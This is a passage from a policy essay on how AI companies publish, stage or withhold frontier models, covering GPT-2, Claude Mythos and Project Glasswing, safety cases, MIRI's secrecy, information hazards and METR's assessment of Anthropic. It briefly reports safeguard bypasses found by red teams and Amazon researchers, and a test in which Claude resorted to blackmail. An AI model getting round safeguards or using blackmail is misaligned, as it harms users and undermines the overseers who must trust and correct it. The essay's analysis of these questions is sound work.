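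Patel's essay gives some indirect support to the idea that publicity restrains companies. Patel predicts that AI companies may stop releasing their best models, partly because each release could provoke the public and bring a strong government reaction, while secret work would not. Companies would have little reason to avoid that reaction if it did them no harm. But releasing a model also brings the company revenue and customers who would lose out if the project stopped. Announcing the result before selling the model therefore looks better than doing both at once if the main aim is to keep the option of halting.

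### Spreading power and publishing weights

In his principles, Altman favours a future in which power is decentralised over one in which a few companies control superintelligence. He wants OpenAI to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible". But a customer who uses a model through OpenAI's servers still depends on OpenAI, which can change the price or close the account.

Advocates of open weights want users to hold the model themselves. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a policy organisation, thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power, according to *MIT Technology Review Examines Debate Over Open-Weight AI Models* (2026). The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) reports that three providers account for about 88% of US companies' use of AI through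 programming interfaces in live products. Its author works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models, and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the figure does show how few suppliers businesses rely on.

Open-weight models also give users capabilities that a rented service may never offer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. The Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* argues that such models let activists fight authoritarian governments. Open weights also have wide support in industry. By 3 August, more than 270 organisations had signed a letter against premature limits on them, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

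Scott (2026) objects in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* that both sides of this industry debate are heading for the same future, with corporate power intact. The objection has some force even against sincere advocates of openness, because publishing weights spreads control of only one model. The publisher keeps its data centres, its staff and any better model it hasn't published.

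Most of the argument for open weights also concerns models that are no longer strong results. Mozilla, using data from the research groups Epoch AI and METR, estimates that open models are about four months behind closed ones. So companies and governments have usually had some experience with a level of capability before the weights of a comparable model are public. Publishing the weights of a strong result immediately would remove this interval. The benefits that Mozilla describes don't seem to require immediate release, since a cassava farmer loses little by waiting four months. The argument about concentrated power is different, because a four-month lead might matter a great deal if AI is rapidly improving AI.

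### Misuse, help to rivals and irreversible release

Lifland accepts that delaying public release of the first models with a real risk of catastrophic misuse probably reduces that risk in the short term. Over one to five years the effect is less clear, because release also lets more people learn about the dangers and build defences. Lifland guesses that delay is harmful over the longer term, because the worst weapons may come from technologies that future AI invents, and a society with little contact with advanced AI would handle those badly.

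The balance also depends on the type of attack. Biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but a model can refuse to help with them without hindering many defenders, whereas refusing cybersecurity questions hinders people trying to fix software. Lifland concedes that the best policy against misuse might be to keep public models well behind the most advanced ones, so that defenders always have better tools than attackers. This would take discipline and cost a lot of money, and a sudden jump in public capability could then catch society unprepared.

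Altman answers the misuse objection more bluntly, saying the world should accept some misuse, scams and hacks because AI's benefits far outweigh them (Revell, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*). This reasoning makes sense for fraud, which societies already tolerate at some level. It is harder to apply to a pandemic, where a single failure could outweigh years of benefits, and Altman himself treats preventing catastrophic harm as a separate responsibility in his principles.

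Lifland thinks the biggest drawback of public release may be that it helps rivals, who can use the released model for their own research or train their models on its answers (distillation). Both would bring dangerous AI closer and shrink the leader's advantage. Parker Whitfill gives a hypothetical example in which OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7 and GPT-7 to build GPT-8. A rival with access to GPT-8 could then use it to build GPT-9, and could even take the lead without paying for the intermediate models.

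Developers can try to block the use of a released model for frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun to do, and Patel's rule allows this. Lifland guesses that the benefits of release still outweigh the help to rivals. Whitfill questions whether a company could enforce such a ban, legally or technically. If it can't, Patel's 90-day wait would be dangerous unless it applied to every serious competitor, because a rival could spend those 90 days using the new model while its developer was forbidden to. Patel proposes the rule for the whole industry, though foreign companies would be hard to include. Whether news of a strong result also makes rivals hurry, even without access to the model, is a separate empirical question.

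The objection that release is irreversible applies mainly to published weights. Anthropic screens questions to its hosted models for signs of hacking or bioweapons work and can shut down accounts, but it could do neither with a model that people had downloaded. Researchers have also found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests. OpenAI says that developers considering publishing weights should take into account how malicious users could modify them.

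Supporters of open weights reply that openness has safety advantages, and compare it to open-source software. The comparison is only partly convincing, because responsible software users install the new version when someone fixes a flaw, but an attacker who wants an old, unsafe model can keep it. A legal ban on open weights would also have difficulties. Meyers (2026) asks in *Where the Weight Lies* whether anyone could implement one, and Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A company that may later need to withdraw a model shouldn't publish its weights, however good the other arguments are.

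### Publishing evidence without releasing the model

A company can tell outsiders a good deal about a model while keeping it on its own machines. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of software flaws, and gave only selected partners access. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, supports this caution but criticises Anthropic for showing the public a selection of its best results. Anthropic had reported 89% agreement between its security contractors and the model on how severe some of the flaws were. It had not disclosed how often the model wrongly flagged sound code, so outsiders could not tell whether the successes were typical.

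The essay proposes independent auditing, mandatory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. It explicitly does not call for a general release. These measures would let outsiders question a company's decision without giving attackers the model, although publishing some details, such as which systems the model can break into, would need care.

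Pachocki's publication of OpenAI's pretraining figures is another example. The Chinese broadcaster's site 央广网 reports in *“模型太强而不敢发布”？* (2026) that the company's measure of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and that breakthroughs in cybersecurity and mathematics came once it fell below 0.8. Outsiders can use the figures to see how quickly unreleased models are improving, but not whether they are safe. 央广网 suggests that such openness may build more public trust than repeated warnings do.

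Companies could also use such evidence to reassure each other. *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* (Katz, 2026) reports that when Altman was asked in November whether Anthropic's approach was safe, he answered, "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing", and blamed a race "in the fog of war". A company that doesn't know how its rival tests models may assume the worst and hurry. Publishing safety evidence might ease that fear, but evidence of a large lead could make it worse.

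Publishing evidence of a strong result without releasing the model serves some of the arguments for early publicity much better than others. Legislators can learn from the evidence that a dangerous capability exists, which is most of what the argument about halting requires. But evidence alone does little to spread power, and it can't reproduce the discoveries that millions of users make by accident. It also doesn't close the internal-public gap, so Lifland would still object if the company went on using the model to build its successor. As a partial substitute for releasing risky models, OpenAI has suggested releasing tools or technologies that the AI has developed while withholding the AI itself. Mills reports that some people in the industry now favour a similar approach, in which companies keep frontier models internal and release products built with them to the public.

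People also have to believe whoever publishes the evidence. A company chooses which of its test results to publish, and has reasons to exaggerate a model's power to investors and play down its dangers to regulators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced that the company was bringing in outside assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The publication rules matter most for halting, because if assessors find a serious danger but must wait to disclose it, outsiders are no better able to intervene in the meantime.

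## The case for checking first and widening access in steps

Outside assessors are most useful if they see a model before it is widely used. People who want companies to check first would apply this more generally, so that a strong result reaches others only as fast as evidence of safety allows. They don't mind a company announcing that a result exists, but they worry about it handing over the model or enough detail to copy it. They would start with a small group of users, see what goes wrong, build safeguards and then let more people in.

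OpenAI's iterative deployment also moves in steps, but it differs from checking first when nobody knows whether a model is safe. Someone who favours early release will often put the model out to learn from it, while someone who favours checking first will hold it until there is a positive reason, set out in a written safety case, to think release is safe.

### How a safety case works

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), engineers have written safety cases for decades, starting in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Each one argues that a system is safe only for a stated use, or "a given application in a given environment" in the UK Ministry of Defence's wording, which Google DeepMind borrows in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). An argument that fifty vetted companies can safely use a model on the developer's servers therefore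 does very little to show what would happen if anyone could download it.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through an example about cyberattacks. It starts from the claim that releasing a model would create no unacceptable cyber risk. Nobody can test that directly, so the paper breaks it into narrower claims. One is that the model wouldn't make a non-expert as good as a cybersecurity apprentice at finding flaws in critical infrastructure. Because the developer can't try this on a real power station, it sets practice tasks and compares the model's score with an apprentice's.

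The score is the evidence, and the argument connects it to the claim by reasoning that a model which fails the practice tasks would also fail in the real world. The developer has to support that reasoning too, for example by asking experts whether the tasks are realistic. Goemans and colleagues also want developers to write down "defeaters", which are specific ways the reasoning could fail, such as testers giving the model worse tools than a real attacker would have.

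Researchers call this an inability argument, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one for catastrophic risks more generally. It is no use for a model that really can find serious flaws. The developer then has to argue that safeguards would prevent misuse, as Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) do in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Adapted to software flaws, their approach might give a safety case like this:

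- The claim is that opening the model to the public would add less than $50 million a year to the expected damage from cyberattacks by novices.
- The argument is that getting past the safeguards takes so much effort that most novices would give up.
- The evidence comes from a red team, people whose job is to defeat the safeguards, who needed weeks to get help with a representative set of harmful requests.
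- The conditions of use are that the model stays on the developer's servers, the red team keeps trying after release, and the developer fixes new holes or restricts access within a month.

The developer can compare the evidence with the claim by estimating the extra damage as roughly N × (p₁ − p₀) × D. Here N is the number of attempts a year, p₀ is a novice's chance of success without the model, p₁ is the chance with the safeguarded model, and D is the damage from one successful attack. With invented figures of 1,000 attempts, chances of 0.1% and 0.3%, and $10 million per successful attack, the extra damage is $20 million a year, which is under the limit. If the safeguards failed and p₁ rose to 5%, it would be $490 million. Clymer and colleagues derive the probabilities from estimates of how success improves with time, how long novices will persist, and how much the safeguards slow them down.

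Goemans and colleagues avoid a numerical limit because they think it would suggest more rigour than anyone can currently achieve. They are probably right, but the calculation is still a good way to find out which guess matters most. Its scope is also narrow, because Clymer and colleagues consider only novices with less than $30,000 to spend, and a few weeks of extra work wouldn't deter a state intelligence service.

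Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, complain that AI developers write safety cases after they have built the model. They warn of "paper safety", where developers use the document only to rubber-stamp a decision. The evidence can also be weaker than it looks. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes how Barrett and colleagues assessed a Google DeepMind inability argument and found that the test results gave only weak support to its stronger claims, including that the AI lacked basic awareness of its own situation.

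### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI had no formal safety case for GPT-2, but it widened access in steps. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced the model in February 2019. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (weights) and was trained on 8 million web pages. It could continue a given opening for several paragraphs, but it usually took a few tries to get a good passage, and the model sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

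OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. The company feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It knew that some researchers could copy the work, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish.

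The smallest version had 124 million parameters. OpenAI released one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, four outside institutions studied the larger versions, with mixed results. A Cornell team asked people to score the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. OpenAI reported in November that the May version scored 6.07, the August version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The last increase looked small, which made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to produce propaganda for their cause.

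OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of GPT-2's text, but most of the articles such a detector flags could still be human-written. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 articles are machine-written and the detector wrongly flags 5% of the human-written ones. It will catch nine or ten machine-written articles and flag about 50 human-written ones, so only about one in six flagged articles is machine-written. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy. The nine-month delay therefore added little protection through detection.

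By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish a copy but dropped the idea after talking to other researchers. Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published theirs that month. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued that GPT-2 was too easy to copy for OpenAI's delay to work. They put the cost of copying it at about $50,000 of cloud computing and pointed out that the two students had no previous experience of language modelling.

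The students took much of their code from Grover, a similar model, and rebuilt OpenAI's unpublished dataset by following links from Reddit. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports nearly 500,000 monthly downloads of the rebuilt dataset. Language models larger than GPT-2 also existed by November 2019. OpenAI completed its staged release anyway, to give other developers a full test case.

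OpenAI concluded that it had seen "no strong evidence" of misuse so far. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI based this on monitoring online forums. It found some people discussing misuse, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the discussion to media attention after the first announcement, so the warning itself may have given people the idea. They also admit that they couldn't see what governments or skilled criminals were doing.

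GPT-2 probably wasn't good enough to be very dangerous, which is also Altman's later view, and this seems a better explanation for the lack of misuse than the delay in releasing it. If the delay had been holding back serious harm, some of that harm should have appeared once full-size copies were public, and The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that it never did. The best remaining defence of the delay is that the field needed practice. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision at the time because developers must get used to considering misuse. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release did little good because GPT-2 was easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent.

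### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement, later helped to found Anthropic. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. Some of the news was already out because a draft post had leaked through a misconfigured publishing system, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

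Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives Mythos Preview's ability to find and exploit software flaws as the reason for checking first and widening access in steps. The model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all without human guidance. One had sat for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model could also turn flaws into working attacks. The Decoder reports that it produced 181 in a test on the Firefox browser, where Anthropic's previous model had produced two in several hundred attempts.

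Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

The company also published a system card, its first for a model it was not selling to the public. Anthropic wanted to document the model and learn from it while preparing safeguards for later ones. In a footnote, the company confirmed that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction, so it could have lifted it at any time without breaking the policy.

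Access changed quickly over the following months.

| Date (2026) | Change in access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations have Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends the project to about 150 more, in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | The public gets Claude Fable 5; Glasswing partners get Claude Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends both models for everyone after a US government order |
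| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 6 October | Security professionals can apply for three tiers of access, which include Mythos 5.1 |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has more safeguards. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each conversation. If they detect a request about cyberattacks or most kinds of biology and chemistry, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. Before the launch, the company paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

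Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarks on how fast this was. The public release came nine weeks after the restricted announcement, compared with nine months for GPT-2. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it said that it had them. An outsider reading both posts cannot tell what evidence changed the company's mind, though perhaps the work was almost finished and the first post was merely cautious. A published safety case would have helped explain the change.

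Three days after the launch, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. It had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for all customers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that many weaker models could find the same flaws. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests. The government then lifted the controls, an outcome that Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) calls a "fragile truce".

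Anthropic could comply quickly because it had kept the weights. The order arrived at 5:21pm, and the company announced the suspension the same day. But the suspension only cut off access to two finished models, and the order did not require Anthropic to stop developing new ones.

### What a delay is meant to buy

Delaying the release of a model like Mythos Preview mainly gives defenders time to patch software. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. By that month, the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. A patch keeps working after attackers get an equally good model, so even a short delay can have a lasting benefit. This makes the argument for delay much stronger than it was for GPT-2, where detecting fake text got harder as models improved.

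After a flaw is found, somebody still has to confirm it, tell the people who maintain the software, write a patch and get users to install it. Anthropic acknowledged that these steps had replaced the search for flaws as the bottleneck. If so, giving the model to more organisations may just add to the backlog of unfixed flaws unless they also get help with repairs. Anthropic said it would shift its support towards that help.

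Anthropic also needed time to build safeguards, and it doubled the number of staff working on them in the month before Fable 5's launch. Outside testers needed time too. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends holding independent audits during a staged release, when their findings can still affect what happens next. Before Fable 5's launch, the US government, the UK institute and several private organisations tested its safeguards. Together with Anthropic's own teams, they spent thousands of hours on this testing.

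All of this depends on the model not leaking. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened. A developer that wants to release in steps therefore needs good security from the first step, and each new partner that holds a copy of the model adds to the risk of a leak.

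The first to benefit were mostly large organisations. Anthropic picked the June group partly by how much damage an attack on each member could do, and for most of them an attack would affect more than 100 million people. This was a sensible way to protect as many people as possible with a few hundred places, since everyone who uses the partners' software gets the patches. It also gave some of the world's richest companies early use of a tool that smaller competitors couldn't buy. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all partners, also sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services.

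Anthropic itself estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. Most of them had to wait, and a small hospital or a volunteer maintainer is less able than Apple to cope with a sudden wave of attacks. Fable 5 also served scientists less well, because it passed most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model. Anthropic planned separate access for a small number of biology researchers.

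### Marketing, and delay that rivals undo

Saying that a model is too dangerous to release is excellent publicity. In February 2019 the digital-rights group EFF criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up, whether or not withholding GPT-2 was right. The developer Simon Willison also made the point about publicity in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* (2026), but thought that Anthropic's caution was probably justified.

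Anthropic replies that people can check its evidence. It published details of some flaws once the maintainers had patched them. For many of the others it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the full description of the flaw. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic reveals the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company already had the description when it published the hash. This proves that individual finds were real, but it doesn't show how often the model was wrong, which was the complaint in the essay on Schneier's website.

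People outside Anthropic had noticed the change too. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, said that AI-written security reports had quite suddenly stopped being obvious rubbish. His account is good evidence that the danger was real. But it concerned AI tools in general, so it also suggests that holding back one model could only have a limited effect.

Rivals can undo a delay entirely, as the Brown students showed. OpenAI defended its staged release of GPT-2 partly by arguing that other developers might show similar restraint. Grover's developers also released it in steps, and Hugging Face kept some of its language models back. Yet Solaiman and colleagues concede that OpenAI didn't know before its announcement whether or how soon other laboratories would publish something similar, and they recommend better communication between companies. A developer that doesn't know how close its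 rivals are can't judge how long a delay will stay useful.

Any determined group could reproduce GPT-2 for $50,000, whereas only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so a delay should hold for longer. It won't hold indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't argue that it will, and treats the expected arrival of rivals as the reason to get defenders ready quickly.

### Who should choose, and testing on the model of aviation

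It is harder to answer the complaint that a private company shouldn't decide who gets a powerful tool. Anthropic chose the partners in April, set the terms and judged its own safeguards. Partners might also fear losing access if they criticise the model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed a neutral "staged release board" in 2021 so that someone other than the developer would select the early users. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run work like Glasswing.

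In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* went further and called for mandatory testing, modelled on how the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft safety. Anthropic had previously supported laws that only required disclosure. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed the real ones. In Amodei's view, this changed when Mythos Preview showed that the risks had arrived.

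Under the proposal, a qualified third party would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If a model failed, the government could block or reverse its release. Companies would also have to protect their models' weights and report serious incidents promptly.

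Amodei wants to limit this power to the four risks and to guard against political favouritism. The June order shows why a company might want such limits. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complains that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the law to set out a transparent process. It also warns that if withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak became the general standard, nearly all new releases would stop. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the warning is reasonable because no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak.

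On the comparison with aircraft, Feakins and colleagues point out that engineers don't consider an aircraft safe merely because it didn't crash in tests. They rely on careful decisions throughout its design. An AI regulator that only tested finished models would copy the last part of aviation safety and leave out most of the rest. Amodei's proposal covers the security of the weights, but not how companies should design or train a model.

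The proposal also does not clearly cover internal use. The government would have power over "deployment". If that means only release to customers, a company could fail the test and keep using the model for its own research, which is the outcome Lifland fears. Amodei accepts that tougher rules may become necessary if AI comes to resemble weaponisable nuclear material more than aircraft, but argues against adopting them before the danger is that great.

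## The case for keeping results and methods secret

Supporters of early release and of staged release both expect outsiders to eventually get the model or something like it. Some people who fear losing control of AI instead want a project to hide its most important results, and especially the methods behind them, until it knows how to make the AI safe. Companies also keep secrets to stay ahead of rivals, and outsiders often can't tell whether a company is keeping something secret for that reason or for safety.

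### Why holding back might require secrecy

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In November 2017 he wrote *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* for a researcher who had asked what a good AGI project would look like. Such a project, he wrote, would need trustworthy leaders, a commitment to the common good, security against spies, a deep understanding of how hard alignment is, and enough resources to stay at least a year ahead of less cautious projects. It would also need what Yudkowsky calls closure, the ability to keep research within a trusted group rather than let it get out by default.

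AGI projects can keep their work secret to different degrees. In the weakest version, researchers are allowed to leave a discovery unpublished, but colleagues tell them that someone else will publish it within six months and suspect them of arrogance for worrying. A better project has a group that keeps its work secret inside an otherwise open organisation. Yudkowsky considers secrecy adequate only when everyone on the project agrees with it and people learn only what they need for their own work.

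Yudkowsky argues for such strictness because he thinks a careful project can't avoid a period of at least a year when it has an AGI but can't yet use it safely, even for the one task he considers essential, which is preventing anyone else from destroying the world with another AGI. In that time, anyone with the code could strip out the safety measures, favour capability over transparency and run the system at full power. The careful project avoids disaster by not doing this, but its restraint doesn't help if somebody else has the code. If several governments or companies obtained it, each would fear the others, and Yudkowsky expects that at least one would go ahead. He thinks even a leak of the main ideas could let a rival build an unsafe AGI with a tenth of the labour.

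On this view, a halt is useful only while the result stays inside the project, because after a leak a company can stop its own training run but not anyone else's.

One can accept this reasoning and still doubt that it applies to today's companies. The careful project Yudkowsky describes needs a lead of a year or more, and by Amodei's account the US frontier companies are only months apart. Secrecy can help a company keep a lead it already has, but can't create one. Yudkowsky's security standard would also rule out running AGI code on a commercial cloud such as Amazon's, through which Anthropic sells its models. In a later *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he doubted that even a handful of coordinated projects could stop somebody else from building AGI three months to two years later.

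In MIRI's *2018 Update*, Nate Soares, then its executive director, announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. Soares reasoned that ideas which make AI easier to understand may also make it easier to build, and that researchers think more freely if they don't have to ask whether each new idea is safe to publish. But the policy made it hard for donors and other researchers to judge MIRI's work.

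In December 2020, MIRI acknowledged that the research directions behind its nondisclosure policy had largely failed. Since 2024 it has put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, and its leaders campaign openly for an international halt. Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). MIRI now publicises a danger, whereas it had withheld technical ideas, so this isn't quite a reversal. Its record is poor evidence on whether nondisclosure prevents harm, since the research it withheld may have contained little that a rival could have used.

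### Information hazards and the unilateralist's curse

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general worry a name in *Information Hazards* (2011). An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information which may cause harm or help someone to cause it. Bostrom distinguishes several kinds, and three of them match things that an AI company might disclose:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. Model weights and training code are comparable.
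- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, and an outline of a new training method could work in the same way.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing people towards something they could already have found. OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2 may have had this effect.

Even if a company withholds its code, announcing that a result exists can be hazardous because it may help rivals. How much it helps them is an empirical question.

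Even if every company tried to weigh these hazards honestly, the group would probably disclose too much. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). They imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

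In their model, each member of a group estimates the value of an action with some error. Anyone whose estimate is positive can act alone, so the most optimistic member decides for everyone. Suppose five groups hold the same dangerous result, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging that disclosure is safe. The chance that all five stay silent is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one discloses is about 41%.

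This calculation assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance would be only 10%. AI companies are probably somewhere in between, because they hire from the same pool of people and read the same papers but run many of their tests in private.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three kinds of remedy. The groups can share their evidence and discuss it before anyone acts. If they can't talk, each can treat the others' inaction as evidence that its own estimate is too high. Or they can defer to a common rule, such as a majority vote. With the same five groups, a binding vote would go wrong only if at least three were mistaken, which has a probability of less than 1%. Without a vote, each group would have to cut its own chance of error from 10% to about 2% to bring the overall chance down to 10%.

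These remedies are hard to use in a secretive industry. A company can't consult others who have the same result unless it knows who they are, and asking around would reveal that it has the result too. Limited communication between companies therefore seems necessary, even for people who want to keep dangerous results from the public.

The curse also works in reverse when any one member can block an action. The most pessimistic member then decides, and the group acts too rarely. A disclosure that needs approval from safety staff, lawyers and the communications department may be blocked this way even if most of them support it.

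### Commercial secrecy and safety research

Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the Financial Times in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. The company held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers had to persuade several staff members before publishing. Former researchers said it had become particularly cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rivals. Under rules like these, Google might well have delayed its 2017 paper on the transformer.

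A six-month delay on publishing training methods could unintentionally improve safety, since it slows everyone who would have copied them. Withholding a paper because it makes a company's own model look unsafe harms safety. Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* in the same month, so the rules didn't end its safety publishing. It is unclear whether they still apply in the same form.

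OpenAI has also left much of its safety work unpublished, according to Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left the company in 2025 and wrote that it should do more to publish this work. The reason may often be that writing a paper takes time and many results are small. Even so, other laboratories may repeat the work, or build stronger models without a technique that would have made them safer.

Companies also have reasons to hide bad news. When Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude had resorted to blackmail in a test, many journalists treated this as a fault in Claude. Anthropic soon found similar behaviour in models from several other developers. If the company that looks for a problem gets the blame for it, its rivals may decide not to look, or not to publish what they find.

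*My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus et al., 2025) found that makers of self-driving cars, a close comparison to AI companies, were reluctant to share crash data partly because they regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. AI companies have a weaker commercial reason to compete on catastrophic risk, because when a customer chooses a safer supplier, almost all of the benefit goes to other people. A company that cared mainly about that risk would have good reason to give its safety methods away.

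### Who controls a secret project

Secrecy also concentrates power, as Yudkowsky's own account shows. He expects the first AGI to be too weak to defend against a true superintelligence, so its operators would have to watch every other project closely and stop anything that might destroy the world. This would give them a veto over all later uses of such AI. If they used it badly, Yudkowsky thinks, humanity could permanently lose nearly everything valuable about its future.

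Yudkowsky requires a project to have trustworthy leaders as well as the ability to keep its research secret. But outsiders can't easily judge whether leaders deserve trust without seeing what they do. His solution depends mostly on choosing the right people beforehand. In a project he would consider adequate, the technical leaders would have the means to erase the disks if the board suddenly decided to open-source the AI, and the board wouldn't object.

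Such a measure would be an effective way to halt a project, but it leaves the decision to technical staff. At OpenAI, a similar arrangement would weaken the board, the one body that can overrule the chief executive. Secrecy makes it more useful for insiders to halt a project, but it also makes outsiders less likely to halt one. Whether this is a good trade depends on whether insiders with a strong result would choose to stop.

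### METR's assessment of Anthropic

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* is a clear recent example of how secrecy affects outside checks. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published it on 5 November 2026 to assess whether Anthropic's models are improving faster than before and how much of any change is due to AI.

METR had far more access to Anthropic than outsiders normally get. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

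Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the data covered unreleased models and the dates when most employees got access to them. If a model was later made public, those dates show how long staff had been using it before then. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could decline individual requests for information.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analysis methods gave estimates from 1.1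 to 2.9.

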